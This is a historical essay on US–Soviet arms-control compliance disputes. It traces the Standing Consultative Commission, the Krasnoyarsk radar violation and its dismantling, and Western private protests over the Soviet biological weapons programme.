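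Graybeal considered this the only legitimate Soviet complaint, and it took about six years to settle. Much as the Soviets had in the other cases, the United States denied a breach, gave an innocent explanation and eventually changed its practice without admitting fault. Changing course this way would have been harder after a public charge.

The Soviets also seem to have raised some questions to balance those from the Americans. In 1975 they asked about 177 American silos for obsolete Atlas and Titan missiles, most of which by then belonged to private owners or local governments. Buchheim said that if Soviet activities became too prominent on the agenda, the Soviets would find something for the Americans to defend.

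### Whether private handling worked

Buchheim defended the commission by arguing that every Soviet practice the United States had questioned had either stopped or, once more information was available, proved to be no cause for concern, and that none had affected the strategic balance. A Senate committee's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* predicted that the Soviet Union would exploit every ambiguity it could, but still judged the commission valuable for resolving disputes.

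The commission also dealt with one outright violation. The Soviet Union could add missile launchers on submarines if it dismantled older launchers on a fixed schedule, and by early 1976 it was behind schedule on 41 of them. Its delegation admitted this before the United States could raise it. The Soviets promised to catch up by 1 June and agreed to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until they had. According to the State Department, they met both conditions. The columnist Jack Anderson alleged in 1979 that the dismantling had continued until October, but a CIA official told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there was no evidence the Soviets had ever had more operational launchers than the agreement allowed.

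Critics had a better example in the SS-19, a Soviet missile with about 50 per cent more volume than the one it replaced. The Interim Agreement barred converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but Soviet negotiators had refused to define "heavy". The United States had announced its own definition, under which the SS-19 was heavy. When the United States raised the issue in early 1975, the Soviets replied that the two sides had settled it in 1972. The commission then left the question to the SALT II negotiators, who accepted the SS-19 as the upper limit for a light missile. The Soviet Union kept a weapon that the United States had tried to prevent, although the Interim Agreement had never prohibited it.

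The SS-19 case also shows that much of the delay arose within the American government. The Soviet Union first tested the missile in April 1973, but American analysts needed time to measure it, and officials then argued over how to approach the problem. The commission opened in May 1973, yet the United States raised no compliance question there until 1975. Some Soviet activities had continued for a year or more by then, but the radar activity ended within weeks of the American complaint. The objection that the Soviets gained time therefore applies at least as much to Washington's procedures as to private talks.

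Secrecy is harder to defend because few people outside the executive branch could see the whole series of incidents and judge it. In *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, one critic wrote of a "massive" Soviet concealment effort since 1972 and doubted Moscow's good faith. Each incident might have an innocent explanation while the series still suggested a policy of testing the limits. Six congressional committees learned of the understandings the commission reached but did not receive the minutes of the working group that considered which suspicions to raise.

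### Disclosure during the SALT II debate

Confidentiality began to cause political trouble well before SALT II. Newspapers and magazines carried reports of Soviet violations in late 1974, and Moscow complained about the leaks in the commission in January 1975. A year later the Pentagon drafted an unclassified account for Congress. The draft acknowledged that restricting the facts may have fed rumours and been "somewhat self-defeating". Gerald Ford wrote on it that it "may answer responsible critics".

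Jimmy Carter faced a larger campaign because SALT II needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Everard's *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration* describes how the Committee on the Present Danger, a group formed in 1976 to warn of Soviet military power, began arguing publicly against the treaty about two years before Carter signed it. By the end of 1979, its leaders had taken part in 479 broadcasts, press conferences, debates and speaking engagements. Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, joined the attack with a *Reader's Digest* article titled "Arms Control: The Russians Are Cheating!"

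In February 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance responded with an 18-page report to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Time's *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* (1978) reports that he drew on the commission's secret proceedings and concluded that the Soviets had exploited loopholes but had committed no clear-cut violations. Senate supporters of arms control praised the report, while an aide to a leading sceptic called it "a real whitewash". In March the Soviets objected that the disclosure broke the commission's privacy rule. The United States replied that the public needed the information, and the Soviets had not formally raised the matter again by July 1979, when the State Department published a fuller account.

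That account came out a month after Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II and covered the questions both sides had raised. The Senate committee then questioned Graybeal and Buchheim in a secret hearing on 25 September and released the transcript, with deletions, on 7 November. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that officials told the public that all the issues were satisfactorily resolved but didn't explain what that meant. He said people were more likely to believe a specific, unanswered charge than a general assurance. John Glenn doubted that a president who had just spent heavily on promoting a treaty would want to report violations of it. Graybeal replied that an administration that valued the treaty would raise problems early, because an unanswered suspicion would undermine it.

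The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter set the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, though the treaty's opponents believed they had already defeated it that summer. They objected to much more than the compliance record, so the treaty's fate is weak evidence against disclosure. But because the administration had released the facts while answering accusations and seeking Senate votes for the treaty, even its accurate reassurances looked like advocacy.

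### The commission after 1981

Many members of the Committee on the Present Danger took posts under Ronald Reagan, and Everard finds that the new administration heavily downplayed the commission during its first term. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, explained why in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*, saying the commission was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities", but "the problem is violations". He argued, with the support of Paul Nitze, the administration's chief arms adviser, that Carter's officials had resolved their concerns by accepting Soviet treaty violations.

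Perle was right that a consultative body can do little if the accused state has decided to keep what it built. But his distinction does not fit the 1976 case of late dismantling, in which the Soviets admitted a violation and agreed to correct it. That violation was minor, though, and they gave up little by correcting it. Tearing down a major installation, such as their radar in Siberia, would have been a much larger concession.

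Defenders of the commission replied that the administration had prevented it from working. Everard argues that public allegations of cheating left less room for useful dialogue. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* went further, alleging that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had ordered the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, to use the sessions solely to accuse the Soviets and had forbidden him to explore questionable practices with them. Weinberger called the process "a diplomatic carpet" under which Soviet violations had been swept.

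Reagan gave a different account in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian). He maintained that the United States had held extensive exchanges in the commission while reporting its findings to Congress, and that he had raised his concerns with Mikhail Gorbachev in person. The commission did continue to meet. *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon, 1988) cites a *Science* report of a new agreement there in August 1985.

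Publicity alone cannot explain the commission's decline. The press allegations of late 1974 came just before its most productive year, and Vance's disclosures in 1978 brought only a Soviet complaint. The Reagan administration was neglecting the commission even before publishing its first list of alleged violations in January 1984. American officials in the 1970s had asked questions and been willing to accept a satisfactory answer. Their successors dismissed such settlements as surrender, so the Soviets had much less to gain by offering them.

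## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the public charge against the Soviet Union

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States questioned the Soviet Union about the radar in private, then publicly charged in January 1984 that it almost certainly violated the ABM Treaty. Soviet officials denied this until 1989, when they agreed to tear the radar down and their foreign minister admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares four cases of cheating, beginning with German rearmament after the First World War, and finds that this was the only one the parties resolved peacefully. If a public charge can make a state reverse a breach, there should be evidence of it in this case.

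### Why the radar broke the treaty

The ABM Treaty prohibited a nationwide defence against long-range missiles. A country could build interceptors and launchers in secret and deploy them quickly, but it would also need large radars to track incoming warheads. Each radar took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build and was too big to hide. The treaty therefore restricted these radars to give each side years of warning if the other began preparing a forbidden defence.

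Both countries also needed such radars to warn them of a nuclear attack. Article VI let them build new early-warning radars only along the edge of their own territory and facing outward. A radar on the border detects an attack early but is poorly placed to direct interceptors over the interior. A separate agreed statement exempted space-tracking radars, wherever they were located. American negotiators had sought a right to approve such radars, and then a right to advance notice of them, but the Soviets refused both.

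The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across about 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. It was plainly illegal if its purpose was early warning, so the Soviets said it would track spacecraft. Reagan's instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty, *National Security Decision Directive 313* in Foreign Relations of the United States, list the reasons American officials did not believe this. The antenna pointed towards the horizon, where missiles would first appear, and would seldom detect satellites in higher orbits. The radar also resembled others that the Soviets had described as early-warning radars, and it filled a large gap in their warning network.

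According to Koch and colleagues, most former Soviet officials now say that the radar was for early warning. A lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost without adequate roads or railways. The officials expected the United States to find the radar at Krasnoyarsk but to treat it as a technical violation. The CIA reached a similar conclusion about the radar's purpose and site in a secret 1986 report, as Hoffman (2010) recounts in *The Glasnost tours*. Pentagon officials suspected a worse motive. They thought the site suited "battle management", which meant directing interceptors against incoming warheads. The radar violated Article VI on either view, but if the Pentagon officials were right, it was also a step towards a nationwide defence.

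### From private questions to a public charge

The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission within a few months of finding it. The Soviet delegation said the radar was for tracking objects in space and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was operating. Waiting that long would have defeated the purpose of the rule.

The matter soon became public. By 5 August 1983 the conservative Heritage Foundation had complained in *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) that the administration was "strangely silent" about new evidence of an ABM Treaty violation. Congress then required a report on Soviet compliance. Reagan decided how to present the findings in a secret directive of 14 January 1984, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1984). Officials would brief Congress and allies in secret, and Secretary of State George Shultz would raise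 the violations with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. They would also consider a letter from Reagan to the Soviet leader. Reagan approved only a "low-profile" public effort of press briefings and an unclassified fact sheet. The directive contains no plan for using publicity to make the Soviets stop building the radar.

The fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984) came out nine days later and covered seven issues with very different degrees of confidence. The administration was sure that the Soviets had broken the bans on chemical and biological weapons, given too little notice of a military exercise and violated two provisions of SALT II. It considered the radar "almost certainly" a violation. On three other charges, about two missiles and the size of underground nuclear tests, it admitted that the evidence was ambiguous and alleged only "probable" or "likely" violations.

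The Federation of American Scientists, in *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), examined five of the seven charges and found "much less than meets the eye". Its analysts, John Pike and Jonathan Rich, thought the government could prove few if any of them. They noted that the United States had never ratified two of the three treaties concerned, and argued that losing the treaties would do far more harm than the alleged violations. They recommended private negotiation and suggested a bargain in which the Soviets would stop work on the radar and the United States would narrow the coverage of two new radars in Georgia and Texas.

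Joint experiments later in the decade showed that their doubts about the nuclear tests were right, but they were wrong about the radar. They ruled out early warning because a site nearer the coast would have given more notice of an attack, and because the Soviets had plenty of experience building in the Arctic. They concluded that the radar would probably guide anti-satellite weapons, a use the treaty arguably allowed. Still, the administration had invited such criticism by listing its strongest charge alongside several that it could not prove.

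Reagan was wary of publicity that year, when he was running for re-election. Time's *A report on arms infractions* says he held back a harsher report from an advisory committee for ten months, then sent it to Congress in October without endorsing it. But in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* of 1 February 1985, he dropped the "almost certainly" and said the radar violated the treaty. That December he reported that the radar and other Soviet activities suggested preparations for a nationwide defence. The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the latest charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

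American officials also took their evidence to allied capitals. Koch and colleagues find that NATO governments accepted that the radar was illegal but were unimpressed by the claim about a nationwide defence, and that allied opinion had little or no effect on the outcome.

### What Soviet officials knew and offered

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. According to Koch and colleagues, neither he nor his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, seems to have repeated the space-tracking story in private talks with Reagan and Shultz. From that October the Soviets offered instead to stop construction at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work on new radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in Britain. The Soviets argued that the American radars were illegal because they were outside American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising older radars that the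 treaty allowed it to keep.

On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, acknowledged in an internal Soviet note that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inward. He also wrote in the note, which the National Security Archive has published, that the Americans were disputing the space-tracking explanation.

In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who favoured more openness about Soviet weapons, took three members of Congress and some journalists to the site. Hoffman writes that they shot an hour of video and took more than 1,000 photographs, and that no one interfered. The congressmen concluded that the Soviets were building an early-warning radar, poorly suited to tracking spacecraft or directing interceptors. They also thought it was too incomplete to count as a violation yet, a view that ignored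 the reason for the rule. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way of acknowledging a mistake without explicitly admitting it.

On 23 October Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would halt construction of the radar for a year. Shultz answered that the United States would accept only its dismantling.

A month later six senior officials, among them Shevardnadze, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, prepared advice for Gorbachev's coming summit with Reagan. In their memo of 21 November, which the National Security Archive published as *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, they admitted no violation and set out three possible bargains:

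- Both sides would mothball the disputed radars at Krasnoyarsk, Thule and Fylingdales and drop their complaints.
- The Soviet Union would extend its halt beyond a year if the United States took similar steps over its radars in Britain and agreed to discuss them.
- As a last resort, the Soviet Union would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

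The officials then rejected "all other" American accusations, which were that the Soviet Union was using its warning radars as the basis of a nationwide defence, giving its air defences a role against long-range missiles and deploying mobile missile-defence radars. They advised against raising "these issues" at the summit and suggested leaving them to the consultative commission. This advice cannot sensibly include Krasnoyarsk, because the officials had just supplied bargaining positions for it. They evidently expected to settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute at a high political level, and proposed the commission for complaints they considered baseless.

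The summit also showed how little the charge had hurt the Soviet Union so far. In March 1987 Reagan had told Congress that compliance with past commitments was "an essential prerequisite" for future agreements. But in December he and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. The Soviets could reasonably conclude that the United States would overlook the violation to get a treaty it wanted badly enough.

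### The debate over a material breach

The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, and the next was due by October 1988. In late June, twenty senators from both parties urged Reagan to use the review to declare the radar a material breach. His national security adviser, Colin Powell, summarised the arguments in the *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, written for a White House meeting on 6 July.

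All the agencies agreed that the restriction on radars was essential to the treaty, and most thought the violation met the legal definition of a material breach. A few disagreed, noting that the United States had known about the radar for four years and had already called it a serious violation. The Soviets also appeared to have stopped work on the radar and had hinted that they might take it down as part of a new strategic arms treaty.

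The officials disagreed more sharply about whether to make the declaration now. Supporters considered it the only honest course, and asked how a later administration could declare a breach in a less clear case if this one would not do so over such a clear violation. Opponents replied that a declaration normally comes with a response, and no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. The United States could already respond in any way the treaty allowed. If it declared a breach without acting, they argued, it might look weak and find later action politically harder, and Congress might pass laws to keep the country inside the treaty. Much of this was Iklé's argument about detection, applied to a legal declaration.

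The disagreement soon leaked. The Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* reported that the defense secretary, the CIA director and the head of the arms control agency wanted to declare a breach. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, they argued that the United States had no forbidden project it wanted to start, whereas the Soviets could build a nationwide defense fairly quickly if the treaty ended. As a compromise, Reagan decided to press the issue at the review without declaring a breach, threaten to consider declaring one afterwards and have the Pentagon prepare possible responses by 1 November.

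On 19 July Viktor Karpov, the Soviet foreign ministry's chief arms control expert, publicly offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. He did not mention Thule or Fylingdales. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* attributed the offer to the threat of a breach declaration. The threat may explain the offer's timing, but the Soviet leadership had held a similar bargain in reserve since the previous November.

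Karpov told the press that the radar was for tracking objects in space. He was more candid in private when the review opened in Geneva on 24 August. American messages collected in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Editorial Note* describe his conversations with William Burns, the head of the American delegation. Karpov conceded that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to fit baffles that would limit it to space tracking and to let American inspectors check them. He later suggested operating the radar jointly. He also suggested that Moscow might have to destroy it, but said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed this, and he asked the Americans not to "rub its nose in it" if the Soviets gave way.

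Burns refused to accept anything short of the radar's destruction. His instructions were to avoid negotiation and technical discussion, and they defined dismantling as demolishing both radar buildings and blowing up their foundations. They also stated that the United States saw no need for a second session of the consultative commission that year.

The review ended on 31 August without a settlement. The U.S. government announced in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that it could not conclude any new agreement on strategic or space weapons while the radar existed, and that it would "have to consider" declaring a material breach. It never made the declaration. According to another *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 January 1989, two days before leaving office, that there was no time to do so.

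### The agreement to dismantle

In September 1988 Gorbachev made a last attempt to save the site by proposing to turn it into an international centre for peaceful space research. Shultz and Shevardnadze discussed this and other solutions that month. Afterwards two American advisers, Nitze and Timbie, concluded in *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President* that the most plausible solution was for the Soviets to dismantle the radar and salvage part of their investment.

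A year later the Soviets dropped their conditions. In a September 1989 letter to George H. W. Bush, Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar, and Shevardnadze confirmed it to Secretary of State James Baker at a meeting in Wyoming. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that he implied the military had misled civilian leaders, who had needed time to learn the whole truth.

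Hoffman calls this claim dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memo. But it let the leadership admit the violation without taking the blame. They could still use this excuse after more than five years of public accusations, largely because the men now in charge had not approved the radar.

The demolition took years. The United States agreed in principle in 1992 to let Russia turn what remained into a furniture factory, and by February 1993 the taller of the two buildings was down from 19 storeys to five.

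### Why the Soviet Union gave way

The Bush administration credited its predecessor's openness about the violation, telling Congress in February 1990 that shying away from it would not have brought a solution this close. Koch and colleagues also give American firmness most of the credit and rank Gorbachev's rise to power second. They add that the Soviet officials who approved the radar had not expected such sustained opposition. If so, the Soviets went ahead partly because they underestimated the chance of a serious response.

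A government can be firm without going public, however. American officials made the same demand in private, and Koch and colleagues think constant diplomatic pressure at the highest levels was probably the most effective part of the campaign. Construction continued until October 1987 despite the public findings of 1984 and 1985. The United States also attached little penalty to those findings. In May 1986 Reagan ended his policy of observing the SALT II limits and sped up work on a cruise missile in response to Soviet violations in general, but he took no measure specifically against the radar.

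Publicity was probably the main reason the United States did not settle for less. By 1988 the Senate had voted overwhelmingly, and the House unanimously, to support the finding of a violation. A president could not easily tell Congress that some baffles had solved the problem, even though the consultative commission had closed earlier disputes with smaller changes. The Senate kept up the pressure after the Soviets gave way. In November 1991, when it approved a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, it warned that it would consider whether the radar was gone before approving START. The public charge gave legislators a clear test of compliance, which the secret settlements of the 1970s had not done.

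Gorbachev's new policies explain more about the timing. He gave higher priority than his predecessors had to better relations with the West, lower military spending and more control over the armed forces. Yet he was in power for two and a half years before he halted construction and for four and a half before he agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The change of leader made the concession possible, but Gorbachev must also have had another reason to make it.

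The Soviet Union most likely conceded on the radar because it wanted arms control treaties. Its main demand in 1987 and 1988 was a promise that the United States would stay in the ABM Treaty, which would restrain the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for defending the country against missiles. The radar made that promise harder to get, and Reagan told Gorbachev in May 1988 that he could not agree to one until the Soviet Union had corrected its violations. Shevardnadze said that dismantling the radar would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to a strategic arms agreement. He also hoped it would strengthen the Soviet complaint about the radars in Greenland and Britain. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted at the time that his admission removed an American argument for missile defences.

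This explanation is compatible with American pressure having worked, because the Soviet desire for agreements gave the United States something to withhold. But the United States did not always withhold agreements over the radar. It had signed the INF Treaty despite the violation, and by early 1990 it had privately decided to sign START once the Soviets accepted its terms for eliminating the radar and made reasonable progress. The two countries signed START in 1991, before the demolition was finished. Gorbachev could not be sure in 1989 that the radar would block START, but he had little reason to take the risk.

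The radar was also fairly easy to give up. It had never operated, and the buildings the congressmen toured were empty. Abandoning it wasted a great deal of money and left a gap in the warning network but did not deprive the Soviet Union of any weapon. Even Karpov, explaining in private why Moscow was reluctant to destroy it, stressed the expense.

Finally, anyone with access to satellite photographs could see where the radar stood and which way it faced, so the United States could make its case without exposing a secret source. Even many critics of Reagan's policy rejected the space-tracking explanation. Satellites could later confirm the demolition. The January 1984 report also accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme, but that programme's laboratories were much easier to disguise. Soviet officials were still denying the charge when Shevardnadze admitted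 the radar violation.

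## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the decision to protest in private

In October 1989, a scientist from the Soviet biological weapons programme defected to Britain with details of the work. The Soviet Union was developing and producing biological weapons, which it had promised in 1972 to give up. That same month, Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty, a much less serious violation. The United States had publicly accused the Soviet Union since 1984 of having a biological weapons programme, but could prove little. After the defection, the American and British governments took the scientist's evidence to Soviet leaders in private and published none of it. Those leaders never admitted the programme while the Soviet Union existed.

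### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. A military biological weapons facility stood just upwind of the neighbourhood where they fell ill, as Hoffman (2010) points out in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In March 1980 the Carter administration privately asked the Soviet government for an explanation, but within days the matter was public. Soviet officials answered that the victims had eaten tainted meat.

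The story was hard to disprove because anthrax occurs in livestock and people can catch it from infected meat. According to a University of Maryland lecture on the Soviet programme, the Carter and Reagan administrations delivered six or seven démarches on the subject. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the convention or destroying détente. The two sides were still exchanging questions and answers in 1989, when the US State Department (1989) drafted a further response about the Sverdlovsk facility. Moscow had supplied information about the facility's location in August 1988 and corrected it that December.

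Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official of the weapons programme who defected in 1992, later said in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that the facility had manufactured anthrax weapons and held hundreds of tons of them. The United States had no such witness in the 1980s.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Britain's original draft also prohibited research on them and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Richard Nixon had already renounced the American arsenal and did not take the agreement seriously. The day after signing it, he called it "that jackass treaty on biological warfare" (Hoffman, *The Dead Hand*, 2011).

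A member that suspected another of cheating could do little under the treaty. Article V only commits members to consult and cooperate. Members agreed in 1980 that experts could hold a consultative meeting, and in 1986 and 1991 they worked out how a member could request clarification. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) explains that such requests go to the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that handle its formal business. The Soviet Union was one of them. A member could also complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but neither procedure required a suspected member to let anyone into its laboratories.

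Satellites could not make up for the lack of inspectors, because a fermenter that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that grows bacteria for vaccines. The Soviet Union took advantage of this in 1973, when it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the weapons research. Each institute had an "open legend", or cover story, that it did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of the work really was civilian. Employees with a higher clearance heard a second story, that the institute was developing defences against germ warfare. Only those with the highest clearance knew the true purpose. At Vector, a virus research centre in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

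The "Yellow Rain" charge had also damaged American credibility, and according to the Maryland lecture, the Soviet programme never produced the fungal toxins at issue. Christopher Davis, who worked on the subject for British defence intelligence, recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that academics cast doubt on the suspicions throughout the 1980s and that the intelligence agencies took a lot of criticism. His colleagues were convinced by the mid-1980s that the programme existed, but they knew little about its weapons.

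### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik supplied that knowledge. Since the 1970s he had directed a Leningrad institute of Biopreparat, which had 25,000 employees. He defected in late October 1989 on a business trip. Urban (1993), who interviewed him for *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, reports that the institute studied how to make germ agents more effective as weapons. Pasechnik had worked on a strain of plague meant to resist the antibiotics that Western doctors would use against it.

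British officials questioned him for months and soon shared what he told them with the United States. Davis remembers being dismayed by the first report because it indicated that part of the programme was strategic, meaning that the Soviet Union intended to use the weapons against whole populations and not just on a battlefield.

George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December, about three weeks after the Berlin Wall fell, and did not bring up the programme. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk by Hoffman, attributes his silence to political reasons. By April 1990 Bush and Margaret Thatcher had authorised a formal protest, but the British public was not told. The British government had by then been collecting evidence of a breach of the convention for six months. On 27 April a Foreign Office minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that any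 such evidence "would be a serious matter", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 27 April 1990 vol 171 c371W* (1990).

### How Soviet officials chose concealment

Soviet officials knew that Pasechnik had defected and expected questions. Internal papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official who had privately acknowledged the radar violation in 1986, show how they responded.

A memorandum of 19 December 1989 records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk deaths, although its drafters hinted that the military compound might have been involved. On 5 January the foreign ministry proposed being slightly more open. Under a draft resolution it circulated to 15 people, the Soviet Union would tell the West that it was investigating the accident and offer to exchange some information with the United States.

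Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later, insisting that there had been no accident at the compound. He also opposed any exchange with the Americans because it would contradict Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, by now a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, still complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons by circulating the draft.

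The foreign ministry's proposal therefore lasted less than a week. Yazov's objection also shows how earlier lies made it harder to be honest. Even a partial disclosure about Sverdlovsk would have cast doubt on fifteen years of Soviet declarations, including the statement, made when the country ratified the convention, that it had no biological weapons.

### The démarche and the leaders' talks

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint démarche to the foreign ministry. They said their governments had information that the Soviet Union was running a large, secret biological weapons programme. According to the Maryland lecture, their message was that they wanted to settle the matter quietly, without public discussion.

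Gorbachev asked for an explanation from Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry as a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Zaikov replied the next day in a letter to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze. He acknowledged that the defence ministry had twelve weapon formulas by 1985 and the means to use them, and he alleged that the United States was doing the same work. Hoffman finds his history of the programme very selective, and the Maryland lecture identifies some of it as disinformation.

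Also on 15 May, Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov and three other officials submitted instructions for talks with Secretary of State James Baker. The CPSU Politburo (1990) approved the instructions the next day. Soviet negotiators were to offer Baker an agreement on "increased transparency", which the two governments could draft by the autumn. The instructions contained no admission about biological weapons.

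Zaikov sent Shevardnadze his letter on 15 May. Two days later Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing at Zagorsk, a town north-east of Moscow with a famous monastery, where the defence ministry also had one of its biological weapons institutes. In the car, with only two interpreters present, Baker raised the programme and handed over a short paper on what the United States knew. He recalled Shevardnadze answering that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out".

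Bush discussed the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. The Maryland lecture is scathing about Bush's performance in these exchanges. If Gorbachev's book and the Soviet records are reliable, Bush kept saying he was not sure of the facts, and he did not deliver the CIA's ten-page summary himself.

Thatcher was blunter when she met Gorbachev in Moscow on 8 June. She told him that Britain had information about Soviet work on biological weapons, which caused it "grave concern". He replied, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." During the same visit he suggested that a united Germany should confirm its renunciation of biological weapons, according to a letter by Thatcher's private secretary, Charles Powell (1990), *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin*.

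Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. At the end of the month, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft the reply, which Shevardnadze was to deliver on 1 August. The reply included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to the episode, writing that it might have led Baker to doubt his honesty and that "lying is always unproductive".

### What Gorbachev could learn from his own staff

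A private protest between leaders can work if the accused leader does not know about the breach, finds out the truth and orders a stop. In Moscow, the inquiry went wrong because Gorbachev put his question to Zaikov, the man responsible for the programme, whose office then helped to write the denial. The KGB controlled much of the other information that reached Gorbachev, and its chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, also knew about the programme.

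Officials outside the programme could see that the answers were false but did not challenge them. When Alibekov brought the foreign ministry a written response to the démarche, Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

It is less certain how far Gorbachev himself was deceived. The Maryland lecture lists Gorbachev, Yazov, Zaikov and Kryuchkov as four people who knew everything, but elsewhere portrays Gorbachev as gullible and harried. Urban finds it hard to believe that he never demanded a full explanation after so many Western complaints. Gorbachev's closest aide told Hoffman that the military had promised to close the programme but did not. Hoffman also suggests that Gorbachev may have thought the programme too entrenched to challenge, or feared that admitting to it would damage his reputation.

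Whatever Gorbachev knew before May 1990, Zaikov's letter that month told him that his defence ministry had developed germ weapons after the Soviet Union signed a treaty against them. His guarded reply to Thatcher three weeks later suggests that he understood at least part of it. He could have sent someone from outside the arms industry to investigate, and Baker's papers gave him good reason to. Misleading advice therefore explains only some of his inaction.

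The claim that the United States still had a germ weapons programme may have made inaction easier. KGB officers told Soviet scientists this, though they never produced any evidence. In the 1960s, American intelligence had used double agents to mislead the Soviets about American germ weapons, and after Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, it added the false story that a secret programme continued. The operation ended in 1971. None of the available Politburo documents mentions it, so its influence may have been slight.

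### The visits of January 1991

The private exchanges did secure access to Soviet facilities, which a decade of complaints had not. After long negotiations, a joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991: one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow, and Vector, in Siberia.

Davis was on the team. His hosts used up the limited time with speeches, forbade video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. At Obolensk, a centre for research on bacteria, he asked for light inside a steel test chamber and was told that the bulb had burned out. When a colleague passed him a torch, a Soviet official gripped Davis's hand and would not let go. The inner door of the chamber was heavily dented, which Davis took as evidence that explosives had been tested there as a way to spread germs. The hosts said that the door had fitted badly and workmen had hammered it into place.

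At Vector, his questions about smallpox stopped the tour for an hour or more while the staff made telephone calls. They denied having the virus. Davis concluded from the test chambers and the scientists' answers that Vector had been working on smallpox as a weapon, and he says others later confirmed it.

The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. But they had no power to take the building apart or question staff alone, and a government that wanted to believe the hosts could have pointed out that the visitors had found no weapons. In March 1991 Baker told Gorbachev that there was a "colossal" Soviet programme, and Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy.

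### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement

Boris Yeltsin took over in Moscow when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The United States had given his foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, its intelligence summary around the end of that year, and one of Yeltsin's deputies had prepared a good report on the programme. Early in 1992 Yeltsin told Western leaders privately that the Soviets had lied. He also began to admit the violation publicly, because of American pressure according to the Maryland lecture. In April he banned the work by decree.

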